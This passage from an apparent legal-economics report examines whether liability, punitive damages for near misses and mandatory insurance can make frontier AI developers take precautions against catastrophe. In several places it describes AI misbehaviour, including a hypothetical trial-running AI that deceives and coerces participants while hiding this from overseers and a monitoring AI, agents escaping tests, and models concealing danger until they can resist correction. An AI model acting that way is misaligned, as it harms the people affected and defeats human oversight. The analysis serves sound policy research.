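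Limited assets also undo the main advantage of strict liability, which is discouraging releases whose risks outweigh their benefits. The four possible releases in the earlier example are worth $5 billion, $2 billion, $1 billion and $500 million to the developer. With only $200 billion to lose, a strictly liable developer would skip the precaution and expect to pay $400 million in damages per release, so it would go ahead with all four. Society's gain, net of expected harm, would be just $0.5 billion, compared with $4.4 billion if the developer could pay in full and $3.3 billion under negligence with perfect courts.

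### What victims could collect

The results above depend on whether $200 billion is a realistic figure. A company's market value is a poor guide because it mostly reflects expected future profits, which a disaster might destroy. Cash is an equally poor guide because a company can also borrow, sell part of its business or give victims shares. The California utility PG&E went bankrupt in 2019 after its equipment started a series of deadly wildfires, and it agreed to pay victims $13.5 billion, about half of it in its own stock. Victims can therefore collect much of what a company is worth after a disaster, as long as someone still wants to own it.

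PG&E's customers could not switch to a competitor, but an AI developer's customers and staff could do so within days. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and that OpenAI's staff threatened to leave en masse when its board tried to remove Sam Altman in 2023. Much of what remained would be software, specialized know-how and chips that lose value quickly.

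The law also limits whose money victims can reach. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they invested in a company but ordinarily owe nothing more. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI but would not have to pay OpenAI's victims just because it is a shareholder. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, suggests that xAI is less likely than other startups to be judgment-proof because Elon Musk backs it. Musk might choose to rescue the company, but a court could not normally make him do so.

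A parent company has the same protection from its subsidiary's debts. As Akey and Appel (2020) explain in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, courts sometimes "pierce the veil" and make the parent pay, but usually only if it has abused the corporate form, for example through fraud. Appointing the subsidiary's directors and approving its spending are not enough. A technology group could therefore put its most dangerous work in a subsidiary that owned little and rented computers from its parent. The ARCH Act would cover a parent that controlled the subsidiary's day-to-day decisions about its models, but might not cover one that only set its budget.

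If the damages exceed what a company has, it will probably file for bankruptcy. The filing pauses most lawsuits while a court decides how to divide the assets. Secured lenders have first claim on their collateral, such as a data center, and injured people usually share what is left with suppliers and other unsecured creditors. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion from Asarco and $2.1 billion from Chemtura for cleaning up pollution. All three companies went bankrupt, and Akey and Appel report that the EPA recovered only a fraction of each claim. The AI LEAD Act would let victims seek damages from a deployer if the developer were insolvent, but the deployer might not be able to pay either.

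In mid-2025, Trout asked whether frontier developers could survive a $20 billion judgment. He chose that figure because it is about the most that commercial insurers would cover. Google and Meta clearly could, since each had net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions. OpenAI and Anthropic might have gone bankrupt unless investors put in more money.

Both have grown much larger since then. OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion in September 2026, up from $852 billion in March, according to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports*. If a disaster wiped out 80% of the higher figure, the company would still be worth $280 billion, while a 90% loss would leave $140 billion. Anthropic's revenue had passed $65 billion a year by the end of July, according to another Reuters report, *Anthropic revenue run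 rate tops $65 billion, source says*. If a disaster halved that revenue and a buyer paid three times what was left, Anthropic would fetch about $98 billion. OpenAI's revenue is probably similar, so the same calculation would value it at only about $100 billion.

Google and Meta are much better able to pay, because most of their money comes from advertising, which would continue even if they had to withdraw their AI models. Google's parent, Alphabet, plans to invest $195–205 billion in 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*. That is about as much as victims could collect in total in the running example. A company worth $2 trillion that lost half to three-quarters of its value would still be worth $500 billion to $1 trillion.

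xAI's position is the least clear. It is now called SpaceXAI, so a court might have to decide whether SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, must pay for harm its AI business causes. In mid-2025 Trout valued xAI's 200,000 chips at roughly $4 billion. If xAI owned them, they would cover less than half a percent of a $1 trillion loss.

| Developer | Rough value of reachable assets after a disaster | Main uncertainty |
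|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $100–280 billion | Whether customers and staff would stay |
| Anthropic | About $100 billion | Whether customers and staff would stay |
| Google and Meta | $500 billion to $1 trillion each | Whether the parent company would be liable |
| xAI | Perhaps tens of billions | Whether SpaceX would be liable |

These are guesses based on assumed falls in value, and secured lenders would take some of the money first. A $1 trillion disaster might also cause a financial crisis, in which buyers would pay less for everything. But the differences between companies are large enough to change whether a developer takes a precaution. The developer in the running example skips it under both rules if it has $100 billion of reachable assets, even if courts never make a mistake, and takes it under both if it has $500 billion.

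### A disaster that leaves nobody to sue

An insolvent developer still loses everything it owns, but if a disaster killed everyone or destroyed the courts, no one could collect damages from the developer. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, calls this an "extreme judgment-proof problem" and points out that governments could not pay for such a disaster either.

At roughly $10 million per life, the death of all eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. Even a one-in-a-million chance of that is $80 billion of expected harm, but the developer would expect to pay none of it under strict liability, negligence or any other rule that collects money afterwards. The company's executives would die too, which gives them a reason to be careful, but each would bear only a tiny share of the loss.

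Liability for smaller disasters could still indirectly reduce the risk of larger ones. Trout argues that preventing catastrophes that a company could pay for should also reduce the risk of human extinction, to the extent that the two have the same causes. An agent that escapes from a test and shuts down a hospital, for example, may have exploited a flaw that a much more dangerous agent could also use. But a model that behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist correction might give no earlier warning.

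### Whether companies with less to lose take less care

The best evidence comes from toxic waste cleanup. The federal Superfund law requires those who own or operate a polluted site to pay for cleaning it up, which costs $43 million on average. Before 1998, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay for a subsidiary that had run out of money. Some made the parent pay if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to do so. Others made the parent pay only if there were grounds to disregard the legal separation between the two companies (known as "piercing the corporate veil"). In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests. Parents remained liable if they had run the polluting site themselves, but many now had much less to lose from a subsidiary's pollution.

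Akey and Appel used this ruling as a natural experiment, comparing plants in regions where it had given parents more protection with plants in regions where parents already had that protection. Their data covered 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, with an average of 2.8 plants each. To rule out other explanations, they compared plants with the same parent and plants that used the same chemicals.

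In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic releases into the ground by 5–9% relative to the others. They also cut pollution-reducing changes to their production processes by 15–17%. Output and employment did not change measurably, so the extra pollution seems to have come from less care rather than more production. The effect was strongest in subsidiaries already close to insolvency, as Shavell's theory predicts. Investors also seem to have recognized the value of the protection, because shares of the most exposed parents rose by about 1% around the time the Supreme Court heard the case.

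This is strong evidence that limited liability affects safety, but the effect was fairly small, perhaps because a separate federal law continued to regulate waste at working plants. Frontier developers face fewer such rules, so limited liability might affect their conduct more. But Akey and Appel studied pollution that plants released year after year, and managers who respond to a familiar cost may not respond the same way to a 0.1% chance of disaster.

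Companies can also limit their potential liability losses by having other companies do dangerous work. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied industries whose workers might fall ill many years after exposure to a hazard. By then, a small company that had done the dangerous work might no longer exist. Ringleb and Wiggins link changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in the number of small corporations entering risky industries, which suggests that large firms were moving hazardous tasks to small companies to protect their own assets from victims' claims.

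Later evidence is more mixed. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compares US states that made polluters strictly liable at different times. Strict liability reduced the number and severity of accidental releases. Small firms may have specialized in riskier processes because they had less to lose, but the number of small firms did not necessarily grow.

Texas made the opposite change in 2001, giving companies more to lose by requiring oil and gas drillers to buy insurance against environmental damage they could not afford to pay for. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small drillers' environmental records improved substantially and that they produced less. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records. Small drillers had apparently been taking risks because bankruptcy protected them from the consequences.

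A frontier developer could pay a small contractor to run hazardous tests or look after autonomous agents, though its main training runs cost too much to move easily to a tiny company. If an agent then escaped, the developer might argue that the contractor had been careless, and the contractor would be unable to pay the damages. This tactic would work better under negligence law than under the ARCH Act, whose strict liability would still apply to the developer that trained the model.

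### Other reasons to avoid a disaster

A company's owners can lose far more in a disaster than the victims can collect. If OpenAI is worth $1.4 trillion and a disaster would destroy it, a precaution that halves a 0.2% chance of that disaster is worth $1.4 billion to its shareholders. They would spend $300 million on the precaution even if victims could collect only $200 billion, which alone would justify spending only $200 million. Most of the loss would come from customers, investors and regulators turning against the company, but the precaution would protect the public just as well as if lawsuits had prompted it.

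This is a serious objection to relying on Shavell's model alone, but it assumes that people could trace the disaster to the company and that the disaster would ruin the business. If nobody knew which chatbot had helped a terrorist, no single developer would lose many customers. Managers might also expect the government to rescue a company it considered essential to the economy or national security.

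Shareholders could also lose most of the $1.4 trillion by falling behind a competitor. If the precaution delayed a release and raised the chance of losing the market by just 0.08 percentage points, it would no longer be worth taking for them. Trout believes this race distorts developers' decisions more than their inability to pay does, and doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash. That is an intuition rather than a finding, and both sums are small compared with a $1 trillion loss, but it is a good reason to doubt that being able to pay would be enough to make a developer careful.

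An earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024), claims that raising a developer's maximum liability far above $200 billion would probably make it reduce its activity rather than take more care. If so, limited assets would mainly lead to too many releases rather than too few precautions. But Trout gives no data for this, and the effect depends on which precautions are available. In the running example, for instance, a strictly liable developer starts taking the precaution when it has $300 billion to lose.

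Managers may be more cautious than shareholders, who can spread their money across many companies. Gormley and Matsa (2010) found in *Growing Out of Trouble?* that companies facing the risk of very large liabilities tended to buy unrelated businesses, apparently because managers wanted to protect themselves from their employer's failure. This is the opposite of gambling with money that victims might otherwise claim, but buying a profitable business does not make the original activity safer. Executive pay also matters. Akey and Appel found that the rise in pollution came mainly from companies whose executives earned more when the share price was volatile. AI executives with many stock options may likewise gain more from a big success than they lose from a failure.

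The threat of prison doesn't depend on how much an executive can pay. Shavell suggests that it might influence people who would take too many risks if only their money were at stake, but notes that punishment is costly for society. The high standard of proof in criminal cases would also make it hard to convict someone for leaving out a new and disputed safeguard.

The largest developers can pay for most of the disasters that federal bills call catastrophic, which start at $1 billion in damage. But they may not be able to pay for the very worst ones, which could account for most of the expected harm. Suppose a developer with $200 billion of reachable assets has a 2% chance of causing a $10 billion loss and a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. It could pay in full for the $10 billion loss, which is ten times as likely, but that loss accounts for only 9% of the expected harm.

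The smaller disasters could still change the developer's decision. If the $300 million precaution halved both risks, a strictly liable developer would save $100 million in expected damages from the $10 billion loss and $200 million from the $1 trillion loss, just enough to cover the precaution's cost.

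## Punitive damages for near misses

A developer that can't pay for a catastrophe after it happens might still be able to pay for the risk of one. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes collecting that payment through punitive damages after a smaller accident with the same cause. Economists have a theory of when courts should award punitive damages, but it addresses a different problem.

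### Making up for the cases that victims never win

Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, an injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. Suppose a company's agents destroy $1 million of other people's data, and the victims can trace the damage to the company only one time in four. If the court awards $1 million when they succeed, the company expects to pay $250,000. For the company to expect to pay the full $1 million, the court has to award $4 million, of which $3 million is punitive. In general, the total award should be h/q, where h is the harm and q is the chance that the injurer has to pay. The factor 1/q is the punitive multiplier.

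This calculation does not depend on the company's state of mind. Calandrillo (2012) concludes that courts should award punitive damages even for conduct that is not egregious if the defendant has previously escaped liability. He also warns that enormous awards for merely offensive conduct can deter too much and raise prices.

A damages multiplier could correct for hacking that victims rarely trace, but not for the $1 trillion loss in the running example, because the developer already can't pay that much.

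### An award for the catastrophe that did not happen

Weil (2024) would instead add punitive damages in a case the developer can afford to lose. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its human overseers and from a weaker AI that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm. A system with more ambitious goals might have stayed hidden until it could do much more damage. If the jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $2 billion. Divided among the participants, that would give each $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

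This is a near miss: an accident with payable harm that came from the same failing as a possible catastrophe. Weil's formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages, S, is in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- N is the expected harm from the defendant's conduct that victims could never collect in practice.
- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
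- CT is the total expected harm for which the defendant could pay.
- EP is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury. It measures how far the precautions that prevent this injury also prevent a catastrophe.
- EA is the average of that elasticity across all the payable harms.

EP is 1 if precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. Suppose half of a developer's expected payable harm comes from agents that break into computers, with an EP of 1, and half from bad medical advice, with an EP of 0.2. The average EP is 0.6. Victims of a break-in would receive five times as much in punitive damages per dollar of injury as victims of bad advice.

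Dividing by the average keeps the expected total at N even if every payable accident has only a weak connection with catastrophe. A court would therefore have to decide whether the connection was close enough before using the formula.

N depends on what a reasonable person would have estimated from the information the developer had, or should have had, when it trained or released the model. The jury can't treat the risk as zero just because the catastrophe didn't happen, or as certain just because something went wrong.

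Wrongful death law could also distort N. In the AXRP interview, Weil explains that almost no state lets survivors recover the value of the life to the person who died. They can recover mainly for their own losses, such as lost financial support. If a court applied that rule literally, the damages for a quick and painless human extinction would be zero, because there would be no survivors. Weil doubts that any court would apply it that way, and says state legislatures could fix the rule.

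### The award in the running example

Suppose the developer's model also has a 2% chance of causing a near miss that costs $1 billion, and the $300 million precaution halves that chance to 1%. After a $1 trillion catastrophe, victims could collect $200 billion but not the other $800 billion. Without the precaution, N is therefore 0.2% of $800 billion, or $1.6 billion. The developer would face a near-miss suit only one time in 50, so the award has to be 50 times N, or $80 billion, which is 80 times the compensatory damages.

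With the precaution, both N and the chance of a near miss fall by half, so the correct award is still $80 billion. If the developer is strictly liable and victims always win, it expects to pay:

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages after a catastrophe | $400 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| Compensation after a near miss | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million |
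| Punitive damages after a near miss | $1.6 billion | $800 million | $800 million |
| Total | $2.02 billion | $1.01 billion | $1.01 billion |

Without the punitive award, the precaution would save the developer only $210 million, so the developer would not spend the $300 million it costs. With the award, the developer would take the precaution. The award also corrects the number of releases. A careful developer now expects each release to cost it $1.31 billion, so it would go ahead with the two worth $5 billion and $2 billion and cancel the two worth $1 billion and $500 million.

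These results depend on reading CT as expected harm, which in the example is 2% of $1 billion, or $20 million. Weil defines it that way but then suggests that juries could measure the harm the system actually did. CT would then be $1 billion and the award only $1.6 billion. The precaution would save the developer $234 million in all, so the developer would skip it. Weil's clinical trial example has the same problem. An award of $2 billion makes the company bear a $2 billion risk only if an accident of that kind was certain. If the accident had a 2% chance, the award should have been $100 billion.

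The estimated chance of catastrophe matters just as much. The next table keeps the true chance at 0.2% but lets the court get it wrong by a factor of ten:

| Court's estimate of the chance | Punitive award | Precaution's total saving | Does the developer take it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | $8 billion | $290 million | No |
| 0.2% | $80 billion | $1.01 billion | Yes |
| 2% | $800 billion | $2.2 billion | Yes |

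In the last row, the developer could pay only about $199 billion of the punitive award. Even so, a careful developer would expect each release to cost it $2.5 billion, nearly twice the cost to society, and would cancel the release worth $2 billion. With an error in the other direction, the developer would skip the precaution, though by a narrow margin.

The award is also much less effective without strict liability. If victims had to prove negligence and succeeded only one time in ten, the precaution would save the developer $202 million, even with an $80 billion award.

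### Constitutional limits

The Supreme Court has held that very large punitive awards violate the Constitution's guarantee of due process. In *BMW of North America v. Gore* (1996), BMW had sold a buyer a repainted car as new. His loss was $4,000, and the Alabama courts awarded him $2 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court rejected that award, which was 500 times his loss. It told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the actual or potential harm to the plaintiff, and what civil penalties the law sets for similar conduct.

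*State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) concerned an insurer that had refused to settle a claim against its customer, exposing him to a judgment far above his coverage. The Utah courts awarded $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court overturned the punitive award and said that few such awards would satisfy due process if their ratio to compensation was well above single digits. When compensation is substantial, the limit may be punitive damages equal to it. The Utah court had defended the award partly on the ground that State Farm would be punished in only one case in 50,000. The Supreme Court gave almost no weight to this reasoning, which is the economists' argument for a multiplier.

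A near-miss award of 80 times compensation is far outside these limits. A ratio of nine to one would allow $9 billion in the running example, exactly the amount at which the precaution pays for itself. A ratio of one to one would raise the saving only from $210 million to $220 million. The lower ratio is more likely for an accident that costs $1 billion. In *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008), the Supreme Court cut the punitive damages for the Exxon Valdez oil spill from $2.5 billion to about $507 million, equal to the compensation. The Court was applying maritime law rather than the Constitution, but the case shows how the justices think about very large losses.

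Weil says some precedents support high ratios. The most useful is probably *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for an actual loss of $19,000. The defendant had tried to cheat its victim out of oil and gas royalties worth millions. The main opinion borrowed a West Virginia court's example of a man who fires a gun into a crowd and breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. A jury could reasonably award much more than $10 in punitive damages against him. That is close to Weil's reasoning, but the gunman is reckless, and shooting into a crowd is much more likely to cause serious harm than the conduct in the running example, where the chance is 0.2%.

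*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) is an even bigger obstacle. A jury had awarded a smoker's widow $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case, although it may consider their injuries when judging how reprehensible the conduct was. The Court added that potential harm means harm the plaintiff might have suffered. Nearly all the potential victims of an AI catastrophe would be outside the near-miss suit. If the people suing would have borne 1% of the $1 trillion loss, a court could count only their share, and the $80 billion award would shrink to $800 million.

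The common law also requires that the defendant acted with malice or recklessness. A developer that tested its model carefully before release would normally have done neither, though one that ignored its own test results might be reckless. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that punitive damages might well be justified if a plaintiff proved that the developer released the model despite knowing of a highly significant risk that it would behave in the harmful way. But this would cover only the worst conduct, while Weil's award is meant to apply to ordinary negligence and even to a developer that took every reasonable precaution.

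State courts could drop the requirement themselves. Weil thinks they should, because a company can have too little reason to be careful without being malicious. He doesn't expect them to, and points out in the AXRP interview that they didn't follow Polinsky and Shavell, who are far more prominent than he is. Trout objects that the change would affect all of tort law, not just AI cases, and might still violate due process.

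### What Congress could change

Congress could remove the malice or recklessness requirement for AI cases. It could also override state laws that cap punitive damages or, as in Nebraska, forbid them. It could not remove the constitutional limits, because due process binds federal as well as state law. Weil hopes that a statute would satisfy the Supreme Court by giving developers fair warning of what they might owe. That would address one of the Court's concerns, but not its objection to punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the case.

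A civil penalty might be safer. If the US Attorney General collected the money on the public's behalf, the objection about outsiders would be much weaker. Courts also tend to defer to amounts that a legislature has set in advance. In *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Williams* (1919), the Supreme Court upheld a $75 penalty for overcharging a passenger 66 cents, a ratio of more than 100 to one. But a penalty paid to the government must also satisfy the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines. An $80 billion fine for a $1 billion accident would be hard to defend unless Congress made creating the larger risk an offense in itself.

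Weil would also allow a statute to send part of the punitive damages to a fund for AI safety. That would avoid an enormous windfall for a few plaintiffs, but it would give both sides a reason to settle at the fund's expense. If 90% of the $80 billion went to the fund, the plaintiffs would receive $9 billion from a trial, including their compensation, and the developer would pay $81 billion. Both would therefore prefer to settle for $10 billion. If the developer could settle for barely more than $9 billion, it would skip the precaution, which would save it only about $290 million. A statute could prevent this by requiring a judge to approve settlements and protect the fund's share.

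No federal bill discussed so far is known to base an award on a catastrophe that didn't happen. The AI LEAD Act doesn't specify the amount of its civil penalties, so a later draft could set the amount with a formula like Weil's. Even if a state passed the ARCH Act, victims of a near miss below its thresholds would have to rely on ordinary law.

Weil told AXRP that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue, and that many of the state legislators he talks to are afraid to oppose the technology industry. He hopes that a future alarm about AI will make bans or moratoriums seem possible, so that paying for the risk looks moderate by comparison.

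### Missing and suppressed warnings

Some catastrophes might come without a near miss. A model might behave well until it was capable enough to succeed in causing one, or a terrorist's first successful use of a model might be catastrophic. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, concedes that his proposal would not reduce such risks, because courts would have no earlier case in which to award punitive damages.

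Weil replies that the proposal needs few near misses, and in principle none. A developer that expects to pay $80 billion after a near miss has a reason to be careful even if one never happens. He also thinks dangerous models will often fail in smaller ways first. A model might act only to finish its task, without trying to avoid being caught afterwards, or it might try to take control of computers and money before it can keep them. Even if one model gives no warning, a slightly different version might, and the developer can't be sure in advance which it has built.

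That is plausible for a model that escapes control, but less so for a biological attack. In either case, the near miss has to be much more likely than the catastrophe. In the running example, the correct award is $1.6 billion divided by the chance of a near miss. If that chance is below about 0.8%, the award exceeds the developer's $200 billion, and the cap on what victims can collect weakens the incentive again. Extinction is much harder to cover, because even a one-in-a-million chance of it means $80 billion of expected harm. The developer could pay the correct award only if the chance of a near miss were at least 40%.

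Developers might also prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. Weil's formula partly protects against this. Suppose a developer adds a filter that halves the chance of a near miss to 1% but leaves the chance of catastrophe at 0.2%. The correct award doubles to $160 billion, so the developer's expected punitive payment is still $1.6 billion. Weil says the developer could escape that payment only by eliminating all harm it could pay for.

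But the developer's limited assets let it escape much sooner. If a filter reduced the chance of a near miss to 0.1%, the correct award would be $1.6 trillion, but the developer could pay only about $199 billion. Its expected punitive payment would fall to roughly $200 million, so the filter would save it $1.4 billion without making the public any safer. The jury might also keep awarding $80 billion if it didn't know that the filter had made near misses rarer.

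A developer can also suppress information. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, even though society relies heavily on them to do so. Near-miss awards would make this worse, because an alarming test result could add billions of dollars to N. Weil's standard includes what the developer should have known, so refusing to test would not be a complete defense. But if nobody ran a test, a plaintiff would find it hard to show what it would have revealed.

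### Whether juries could estimate the risk

Juries routinely decide what an injury is worth, but Weil's formula also requires them to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. He suggests they rely on experts and on tests of the model. For each way a model might cause a catastrophe, testers would use one set of tests to estimate the chance that it is able to do so, and another to estimate the chance that it would do so if able. If a model had a 10% chance of being able to disable the power grid and a 2% chance of doing it if able, the combined chance would be 0.2%. Adding up the expected harm from each route the testers identified would give a minimum for N, since they might have missed some.

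Weil points out that regulators face the same problem. To decide how strict a safety rule should be, they have to estimate the size of the risk, at least implicitly, before the model has failed, whereas a jury would know how it failed. This is a fair reply to people who would prefer regulation, but a regulator can revise a rule that turns out to be too strict, while an $80 billion judgment might put a company out of business.

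Weil also says juries need only be right on average. That is true if the developer can pay every award. Suppose nine juries in ten would award $8 billion and the tenth would award $728 billion. The average award is $80 billion, but the developer can pay no more than about $199 billion, so its expected payment is only $27 billion. In the running example, that would still be enough to justify the precaution, which would save the developer about $480 million, but it might not be enough to justify a more expensive one.

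Trout expects the estimates to be inconsistent and to leave out much of what experts know. He also doubts that developers could tell from such awards which risks to reduce, and thinks they might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. If a developer spent $300 million on its defense after a near miss and halved the chance of an $80 billion award, it would cut its expected payout by $40 billion. But it could hire the lawyers and still take the precaution. In the running example, it would give up the precaution only if its lawyers reduced the plaintiffs' chance of winning the award to below about 11%.

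Trout also worries that courts will struggle to find accidents related to uninsurable risks, and this worry is harder to dismiss. He would have developers pay the government for the risk they create without waiting for an accident.

### Hanson's fixed formula

Before Weil, the economist Robin Hanson made a similar proposal that he called "foom liability". "Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself so fast that people lose control of it. According to AXRP, Hanson would give courts a checklist of features that could make an AI system extremely dangerous, such as self-improvement. Each feature present in the accident would multiply the punitive damages by a fixed factor.

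Suppose each feature tripled the total damages. A developer whose accident had four of them would owe 81 times the harm, the same total as Weil's award in the running example. A fifth feature would raise the total to 243 times the harm. A jury would not have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but a disagreement over one feature could change the damages by more than $160 billion.

Hanson wanted a fixed formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil replies that they would still have plenty of discretion, because many of the features are matters of degree. For example, a developer and a plaintiff could disagree about whether a model that helped write its own training code had improved itself. Weil also sees no reason to give every feature the same weight. He would welcome a simpler formula that tracked the risk, and a legislature could write one into a statute, but he doesn't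 think anyone yet knows enough to design it.

A fixed formula would give developers clearer warning of what they might owe, which could help it survive a constitutional challenge. But the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would be as much of a problem as in Weil's version.

### Which incidents of 2026 might qualify

The July intrusion at Hugging Face is the clearest candidate for such damages. Better isolation and monitoring would help prevent both another such intrusion and a much worse escape. OpenAI could argue that its agents had narrow goals and would never have caused a catastrophe. Weil accepts that a developer might owe little if it could show it had good reason beforehand to be confident of this, but he doubts many could.

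Such a case would also have a very high ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. When there is only one kind of near miss, the punitive award in Weil's formula doesn't depend on how much damage the near miss did. If an intrusion cost its victim $10 million, and the risks were those of the running example, the punitive award would still be $80 billion, or 8,000 times the compensation. If such intrusions were common, the award for each would be much smaller. For an intrusion with a 50% chance of happening, it would be $3.2 billion.

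The malicious packages on RubyGems might also qualify, since the same failing could lead to a large cyberattack. But victims would have to prove that OpenAI's agents had published them.

The shooting at Tumbler Ridge is a more doubtful case. Catching banned users who return would stop some attackers but not those who use stolen or open models, so the elasticity would probably be well below 1. The families would also have to prove that ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

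Most of the suits over suicides would not qualify if the failing was a missing age check or a poor response to someone in distress. But some allege a broader failing. Ramakrishnan notes that Adam Raine's parents accuse OpenAI of squeezing months of planned safety testing into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google product. If they proved this, they could argue that the same haste might have let a much more dangerous model through.

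The closest calls may not lead to a lawsuit. If an agent escaped, gained control of a hospital's computers and was shut down before it caused any loss, nobody would have an injury to sue over, so the developer would owe no compensation and a court would have no case in which to award punitive damages.

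## Insurance requirements and government backing

A developer pays a near-miss award only after an accident and a successful lawsuit, but it pays insurance premiums every year, even if nothing goes wrong. A law requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophic harm would therefore make them pay for the risk in advance. Weil's 2024 article on tort law lists such a requirement among the changes that would need legislation.

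### How required insurance could deter

Mandatory insurance could make more money available to compensate victims. A developer with $2 billion of reachable assets has no financial reason to buy cover for larger damages, because it could never pay them. If the law requires it to buy a policy that pays up to $20 billion, the insurer will charge for the risk of paying that money, and the developer can lower its premium by lowering the risk.

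An insurer also has its own reasons to find out how dangerous its customer is. It can inspect the developer's laboratories, refuse to cover some activities or make precautions a condition of cover. Trout notes, for example, that cyber insurers have required customers to use multi-factor authentication.

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) argues that insurers would judge safety better than the auditors in the FRONTIER Act. Developers would choose and pay those auditors, who could lose business by being strict. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. Insurers could also lose customers by being strict, but they would have to pay for the damage that resulted from being lenient. Weil's example is Underwriters Laboratories, which began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who wanted honest tests of electrical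 equipment because they had to pay when buildings burned down.

Insurance premiums reflect only the liability that the law creates. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, criticized the group for suggesting that insurance without liability would make companies bear their costs. If the law and the difficulty of proof leave a developer owing 25 cents per dollar of harm, its insurer will set the premium to cover only those 25 cents.

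### What a $20 billion requirement would change

Suppose a law required every frontier developer to be able to pay $20 billion in damages, from its own assets or an insurance policy. That is about the most that commercial insurers would cover. If the developer is strictly liable, victims always win and the insurer prices the risk correctly, the $300 million precaution in the running example has these effects:

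| Developer's own reachable assets | Sum at stake before the law | Sum at stake after the law | Saving from the precaution before | Saving from the precaution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $200 billion | $200 billion | $200 million | $200 million |
| $2 billion | $2 billion | $20 billion | $2 million | $20 million |

The larger developer can already pay $20 billion, so the law changes nothing for it. The smaller one would have ten times as much to lose, but it would still skip the precaution. Even if the larger developer had to buy a $20 billion policy on top of its own assets, the precaution would save it only $220 million.

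The requirement would work better for disasters that the policy could pay for. Suppose the smaller developer could spend $100 million to halve a 2% chance of a $20 billion loss. Without insurance, the precaution would save the developer $20 million in expected damages, so it would not spend the money. With a correctly priced $20 billion policy, it would save $200 million in premiums and take the precaution.

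### When insurance makes a developer less careful

For the larger developer, moral hazard could outweigh the benefits of insurance. In the earlier example with a 2% chance of a $10 billion loss and a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion loss, the precaution halved both and saved the developer exactly the $300 million it cost. Now suppose the developer must buy a policy that pays the first $20 billion of any loss:

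| | Saving in damages the developer pays itself | Saving in premium | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $300 million | $0 | $300 million |
| Insurance with a fixed premium | $200 million | $0 | $200 million |
| Insurance with a premium that matches the risk | $200 million | $120 million | $320 million |

With a fixed premium, the developer no longer has a financial reason to prevent the $10 billion loss, so it skips the precaution. To restore the incentive, the insurer must cut the premium by at least $100 million when the developer takes the precaution. The premium must therefore reflect at least five-sixths of the reduction in the insurer's expected payments.

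Insurers can also require the developer to pay part of each claim. But if the developer paid the first $1 billion of a $10 billion loss, it would have only a tenth of an uninsured developer's financial incentive to prevent that loss. The rest would have to come from the insurer's prices, inspections and conditions.

### Too few past losses, and too many at once

Insurers usually set prices from records of past losses, and no AI catastrophe has happened yet. Weil argues that insurers have often managed without such records, as when they covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before either had a history of accidents. An insurer only needs a price at which it is willing to take the risk, and it can charge more when it is unsure.

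That extra charge could be very large. Based on his conversations with insurers, Trout reports that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of catastrophic cover for 6–10% of the policy limit. He expects the market to fail well before cover reaches $1 billion. At the same rates, a $20 billion policy would cost $1.2–2 billion a year. If the whole risk of the running example's release fell in one year, the insurer would expect to pay $40 million, so the premium would be 30 to 50 times the expected claims.

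Weil sees an advantage in this, because a developer could cut its premium by making its models easier to evaluate. If better evidence reduced the rate from 10% to 6%, the developer would save $800 million, more than enough to pay for the precaution. But a lower premium rewards whatever convinces the insurer, which might be a good safeguard or just a well-written safety report.

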